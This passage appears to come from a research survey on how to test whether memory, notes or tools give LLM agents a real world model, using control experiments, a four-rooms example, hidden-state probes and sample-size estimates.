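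Telling the model to keep track of the valid evidence and re-examine every rule made little difference, and the model got slightly worse at both changing and keeping its list. Reinforcement learning worked much better. Xu and colleagues gave the model a higher reward the more its list overlapped with the correct one, and the three failure rates fell to 8%, 6% and 19%. On the other task, finding faults in an electrical circuit, the rates fell from 63%, 43% and 95% to 21%, 20% and 35%, even though the model had not trained on that task. The training had also contained no irrelevant remarks, so the model had learned something more general than how to handle its training examples.

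As with Lidayan and colleagues' code-guessing agents, the training put a better procedure for revising beliefs into the weights, while the evidence stayed in the context. Xu and colleagues also added the average difference between the trained and untrained models' hidden states to the untrained model's hidden states. On the task with number rules, failures to change the list then fell by 92% and failures to keep it by 79%, but on the circuits they fell by only 24% and 21%. This intervention suggests that part of what the model had learned was a general shift towards following the evidence, and that the untrained model could already do much of the necessary reasoning.

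Both tasks clearly separate evidence from noise, which real conversations seldom do. The rules of the number game make an expert's opinion irrelevant, but an agent that learned to disregard such remarks everywhere might also ignore a user who correctly tells it that a tool is gone.

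## How to test whether memory or tools changed the agent's model

When an agent does better with notes or tools, there are at least four possible explanations:

- *Better prompting:* the aid makes the model work more carefully or try other actions, whatever facts it contains.
- *Stored answers:* the agent finds an answer it saved earlier and repeats it.
- *A world model in the outside store:* the store describes the environment's states and rules, and the agent works out its answers from them.
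- *A world model inside the language model:* the model's hidden states or weights represent the states and rules. If the weights are frozen, anything new can only be in the hidden states.

More than one can be true of the same agent. A small example shows how stored answers differ from a world model.

### Four rooms in a row

Rooms D, A, B and C lie in a row, in that order, with a two-way door between neighbouring rooms. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible requests for a route from one room to another. The *route agent* has saved three routes and repeats them when asked. The *door agent* has saved the three doors and works out a route each time.

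| | Route agent | Door agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in the store | Routes A to B, A to C, D to A | Doors D–A, A–B, B–C |
| Pairs it can answer | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| After finding the door A–B closed on the way to B | Corrects A to B, but still gives the old route from A to C | Marks one door as closed |
| Corrections needed | 2 | 1 |

The closed door separates A and D from B and C, so 8 of the 12 pairs no longer have a route. The door agent can revise all 8 after one observation. The route agent has to correct its two broken routes separately, and it still has no answer for most of the other pairs.

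An agent that replied "no route" to every question would also get those eight pairs right. The experimenter therefore also has to ask about the other four pairs, because D and A are still connected, and so are B and C.

We can't tell from the files alone which kind of agent we have, so we have to test what the agent does with its file. The saved route from A to C passes through B, so it reveals two of the doors, and the route from D to A reveals the third. A capable model that read all three routes could work out the whole layout and answer all 12 questions. A weak model might fail to combine the doors into a route even if it had the list of them.

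### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Better prompting | Stored answers | World model in the store | World model in hidden states or weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the aid from the start | Gain lost | Gain lost | Gain lost | Gain lost |
| Replace its content with filler from the start | Gain mostly kept | Gain lost | Gain lost | Gain lost |
| Edit one stored fact | No matching change | One answer changes | Every answer that depends on the fact changes | The same if hidden states take the fact from the note; little change if it is in the weights |
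| Ask a new kind of question | Any gain also appears with filler | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Change one rule of the environment | No better at revising | Each stored answer needs its own correction | One correction covers every dependent answer | The same, but with frozen weights only while the correction is in the context |
| Withdraw the aid after learning and clear the context | Gain lost | Gain lost | Gain lost | Gain kept only if it is in the weights |
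| Edit the fact in the hidden states | No matching change | At most the answer being looked up changes | Dependent answers change while the agent is using the note | Dependent answers change |

All four explanations predict that an agent will do worse without the aid, so the common test of comparing performance with and without it can't distinguish between them. The other tests are more useful, especially in combination, but each can mislead, either by suggesting a world model that the agent doesn't have (a false positive) or by missing one that it does (a false negative).

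### Changing the aid

Removing the memory or tool produces a false positive if the agent needed only a reminder to be careful. It produces a false negative if the agent can get the same facts from its weights or from the history in its context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) includes a good check for false negatives. Without memory, its agents scored zero on every set of tasks that depended on earlier information, but 0.83–1.00 on tasks that did not, so they were able to do the work but had no other way to get the missing facts.

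A filler control replaces the memory or tool output with text of the same length, in the same position, that lacks the information. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, gave four models a series of calculations in which some steps needed an earlier result that was no longer in the context. Accuracy on those steps was 11.3% without the result, 100% with it restored, and 0% with an irrelevant value of the same length.

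The models did worse with an irrelevant value than with no value, presumably because they used it as if it were the missing result. Comparing good notes only with irrelevant ones would therefore overestimate what the good notes contributed, so the test also needs a run with no notes. Even then, a large drop in performance after replacing the notes can be a false positive, because the same drop can occur when the notes only stored answers. A false negative is likely if the original notes were vague or repeated what the model already knew.

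A clean way to run such comparisons is to split a run already under way. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes doing this when the harness first replaced an agent's context. One copy kept its memory files, another got blank files, and a third got files from a different task in the same environment. Success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank files and by 11.5 with files from the other task. The copies had the same task state when they split, so luck before the split can't explain the difference.

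The experimenter edits one stored fact by replacing it with an equally plausible alternative, such as marking the open door A–B as closed. The door agent should then change its answers for eight pairs and keep the other four. Counting a change in a single answer as a positive result would be a false positive, because the route agent would also change an answer if one of its routes were edited.

This test often gives false negatives, because the agent may have another copy of the fact or, like Mouseli and Moayedi's file-archiving agent, may be following a plan it made before the edit. The experimenter should therefore remove other copies and let the agent plan again after the edit.

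### Changing the question or the environment

A new kind of question should depend on facts the agent has learned, but its answer should be one the agent is unlikely to have stored. For example, after the agent has practiced finding routes, we could ask which door would cut off the most pairs if it closed. The answer is A–B, which would cut off eight pairs, compared with six for either of the other doors.

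A model might guess the middle door without knowing the layout, so a real test should use less regular buildings to avoid such false positives. A false negative can occur when the model has the facts but can't retrieve them for a question in that form, or can't do the reasoning. Asking in several forms helps with retrieval. To check the reasoning, Mehrotra and colleagues first test the model with everything the task requires. They attribute later errors to missing information only if the model succeeds on this first test.

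The experimenter should change a rule only after the agent has learned the old one, and the agent should get one clear observation of the change. In the four rooms, the rule is which moves are possible, and closing a door changes it. A second copy of the agent continues with the door open, to show what the agent would have done without the change.

Mouseli and Moayedi used this paired design for changes of state. Their agents had written a correct note about whether a file was locked. In one branch, an announcement then said the lock had been switched. The researchers measured how far the announcement moved the agent's actions in the right direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. With its notes in the context, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 when it acted directly and 0.33 when it reasoned first. When the switch locked a file and the model acted directly, it moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes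 and in only 10 without them. After the switch, the notes clearly influenced the model in the wrong direction.

An agent that discards all its notes after any surprise may appear to revise well, so this test needs the four unaffected pairs to detect that behavior. An agent may also be right to treat one failed attempt as an accident. Unless the observation makes clear that the door is closed, the experimenter could mistake this caution for a failure to revise.

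In the last test of this kind, the agent learns using its notes, and the experimenter then deletes the notes and clears the context. If an agent with frozen weights still does better than a new one, a copy of the notes has probably survived, perhaps in another file, and the apparent learning is a false positive. If developers have also trained the model, a wrong answer to one question may be a false negative, so the experimenter should again ask the question in several forms.

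### Probes and edits to hidden states

If researchers have access to the hidden states, they can train a probe to detect whether a door is open, then edit that information and see what the agent does. But if the note contains the words "door A–B is closed", the probe may succeed only because those words are in the model's input. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the probe with an equally simple one trained on the input, as Li and colleagues require for a "learned" world model.

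In Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states identified the locks with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, but a classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.77. The probes' success was therefore very little evidence that the model had worked out the state of the locks.

Researchers should judge the edit by the agent's actions, because its answers to questions may depend on different hidden states. Mouseli and Moayedi copied hidden states from a run with a locked file to a run with an unlocked one. The answer to "is it locked?" depended mainly on the hidden states at the words of the question, while the action depended more on those in the earlier history. After an odd number of switches, Qwen3-8B's direct answers tended to give the outdated value, scoring 0.28 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1.

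An edit that works can still be a false positive. If changing the hidden state alters only the route the agent is about to give, the experimenter may have edited that answer rather than the model's information about a door. Repeating the edit for all 12 pairs would distinguish these two cases. A false negative can occur because the model has several copies of the information, or because the probe is designed for the wrong form or applied in the wrong place.

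### The same state with different notes

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a trained network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. For an agent that learns as it goes, the histories also have to reveal the same facts. The following extension is a proposal:

1. Let copies of the agent explore by different routes. One visits A, D, A, B, C, B, and another visits C, B, A, D, A, B. Both have used all three doors, and both end in B.
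2. Have each copy write notes, and then clear its context so that it must continue from the notes alone.
3. Ask both copies for routes between all 12 pairs and give them the same tasks. Then let both find the door A–B closed, and repeat the questions.
4. Run each history several times, and compare the results of different histories with the results of repeated runs of the same one.
5. Include a third history that ends in B but finds the door to C closed. Its answers should differ for the six pairs that involve C and agree for the other six.

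The third history is necessary because an agent that ignores its notes would treat every history alike. Two copies can also agree on a wrong answer, so the experimenter has to check whether the answers are correct.

The notes may look quite different, since one copy might draw a map and another write a list. Comparing them directly is hard even when they are formal. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write formal models of nine simple games. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a check that they were valid and could run, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. Djaffal and colleagues first matched up states and actions that had different names, but a formal model could still lose marks for dividing one state into two, which need not change any of its predictions. Comparing what agents can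 do with their notes is safer.

The copies need not make identical choices either, because there may be two good routes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) judges whether agents reach the same final state, regardless of their wording or steps. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) similarly judges a summary of an agent's history by whether the agent still succeeds. In a household simulation, the summaries cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71%, with no clear loss of success.

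Success on a single task is too lenient for our purpose, though. Mehrotra and colleagues provide a way to see why. Much as Myhill and Nerode did, they group histories that require the same output for every possible continuation. If there are *N* such groups, the agent has to carry forward at least

log₂ *N* bits

to be certain of success. Applied to the four rooms, with each door either open or closed, this gives:

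| What may still come | Groups | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One question: is there a route from A to C? | 2 | 1 |
| The same question, possibly after news that a door has opened or closed | 4 | 2 |
| Questions about any pair | 8 | 3 |

The note "no route" is enough to answer the single question. But if door A–B may reopen, the agent also has to know whether B–C is open, so the note must record the state of each door separately. An agent that must revise its answers therefore needs a more detailed model than one that never has to. This is why step 3 uses all 12 pairs and a change to a door.

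Whether two states count as the same depends on how thoroughly someone can test for differences. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) develops a related theory in which two histories are equivalent if no agent with a given memory limit could tell them apart by what it observes next.

### How close researchers have come

The nearest experiment to this proposal is by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*. They built a memory twice from the same records about a user, once in the original order and once in reverse, and then asked the same question of both versions. They measured

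*D* = *H*(between) − *H*(within)

where *H*(between) is how often answers from the two versions disagree, and *H*(within) is how often repeated answers from one version disagree. If the order made no difference, *D* would be about zero.

With a memory that kept only one record from each group of similar ones, *D* was 0.53, so the two versions often supported different answers. When the reordering had displaced a record that supported the correct answer, accuracy was 21%. Putting the record back raised accuracy to 88%, while adding an unhelpful record in its place gave 28%. The loss of particular facts therefore explained many of the errors.

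The researchers designed this memory to keep whichever record arrived last, so a large effect of order is not surprising. They also tested answers about people's lives rather than actions in an environment, and did not change a fact afterwards to see whether both versions would revise it. Lehmann and colleagues cite another relevant study, *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged et al., 2026). It has agents learn automata, the kind of world Vafa and colleagues designed their measures for.

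An agent that understood the environment while it could still read its history could fail the proposed test because it wrote poor notes. *The Agent Board* (2026) reports a small trial in which an agent had to resume a task from its own note. When the agent chose what to write, it succeeded in all 20 runs with the shortest histories but in only 1 of 20 with histories 20 times as long. With a checklist of what to record, it succeeded in all 20 runs with the longer histories. To distinguish poor notes from poor understanding, the experimenter should also ask the test questions before clearing the context.

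The next table sets the earlier cases against the tests. A dash means that the study's main experiments did not include the test.

| Study | Remove aid | Filler or irrelevant content | Edit one fact | New kind of question | Change a rule | Withdraw after learning | Edit hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and colleagues: taxi routes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Xin: swaps between boxes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
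| Mouseli and Moayedi: locked files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| Matsutani and colleagues: word grids | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| Lampinen and colleagues: retrieved records | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| O'Neill and colleagues: notes trained into weights | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: damaged notes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – |
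| ARC Prize: GPT-6 Astra | Partly | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Rodionov: game simulators | Partly | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues: learned rules for keys | Yes | – | – | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Toh and colleagues: tools that trade places | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |

Some entries are partial because the comparison changed more than one thing, as with ARC Prize's two harnesses and Lampinen and colleagues' separately trained models. Zhao and colleagues damaged words in the lessons but did not replace a fact with a plausible alternative. Later levels in ARC-AGI-3 require new combinations of old rules, which is a fairly demanding test but not quite a new kind of question.

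None of these studies combines an edit to a stored fact, a question that requires a new inference from it, and a later change to the rule the fact describes. Most tests of whether an agent uses a fact were run in fixed environments, while most studies that change the environment compare agents with and without a memory. Wang and colleagues' experiment with the coloured keys would be a good starting point for combining the two approaches. A researcher could edit the stored rule to name the green key instead of the blue one, see which key the agent fetches, and then measure how quickly it corrects the false rule.

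In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) also propose combining controlled changes with observing agents over time and examining their hidden states. They predict that agents with equal scores will fail in different ways when deployed, but leave the experiments to future work.

### Prior knowledge, length, computation and luck

The experimenter should test the agent in an environment it can't have read about. Random layouts and meaningless names help, but the agent will still have general expectations, for example that doors usually work in both directions. A run without notes measures how well the agent can do by relying on such expectations. The experimenter should also include some buildings where these expectations are wrong, such as one with a one-way door.

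Longer prompts can change behaviour regardless of their content, so the versions of a note should be the same length and appear in the same place in the prompt. Xu, Yang and colleagues kept the number of records and the total length the same when they restored or replaced a record.

Texts of equal length do not ensure equal computation. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with the same number of dots, about 47% of its attempts to move or delete files still targeted locked ones, compared with 6% after its own reasoning. Extra text alone wasn't enough, but writing the reasoning had also let the model build each step on the one before, which it could not do with dots supplied in advance. To control for extra computation, a comparison agent should get as many model calls and tokens as the agent with notes, and use them to write notes about another building. If both agents improve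 equally in the test building, the content of the notes can't be the reason.

An agent's results can vary surprisingly widely by chance. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a model playing a doctor repeated only its final diagnosis, ten times from the same conversation. In 17–34% of conversations, depending on the model, the repeated diagnoses were a real mixture of right and wrong. Task order also matters if an agent learns from each task. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that, in a household simulation, task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points to the success rate, and the model's random sampling contributed 1.1. Experimenters should therefore give both versions of an agent the tasks in the same order and repeat the comparison with several orders.

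A standard approximation gives the number of independent runs each version needs:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the success rate and *d* is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of ten percentage points around a success rate of 50%, each version needs about 400 runs. Splitting runs from a shared starting point can reduce this number, because the two copies have more in common.

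The analysis has to treat each run as one observation, even when the agent answers all 12 questions in it, because a single mistake can cause several wrong answers. For example, if the agent forgets to write down the door B–C, it can get six answers wrong.
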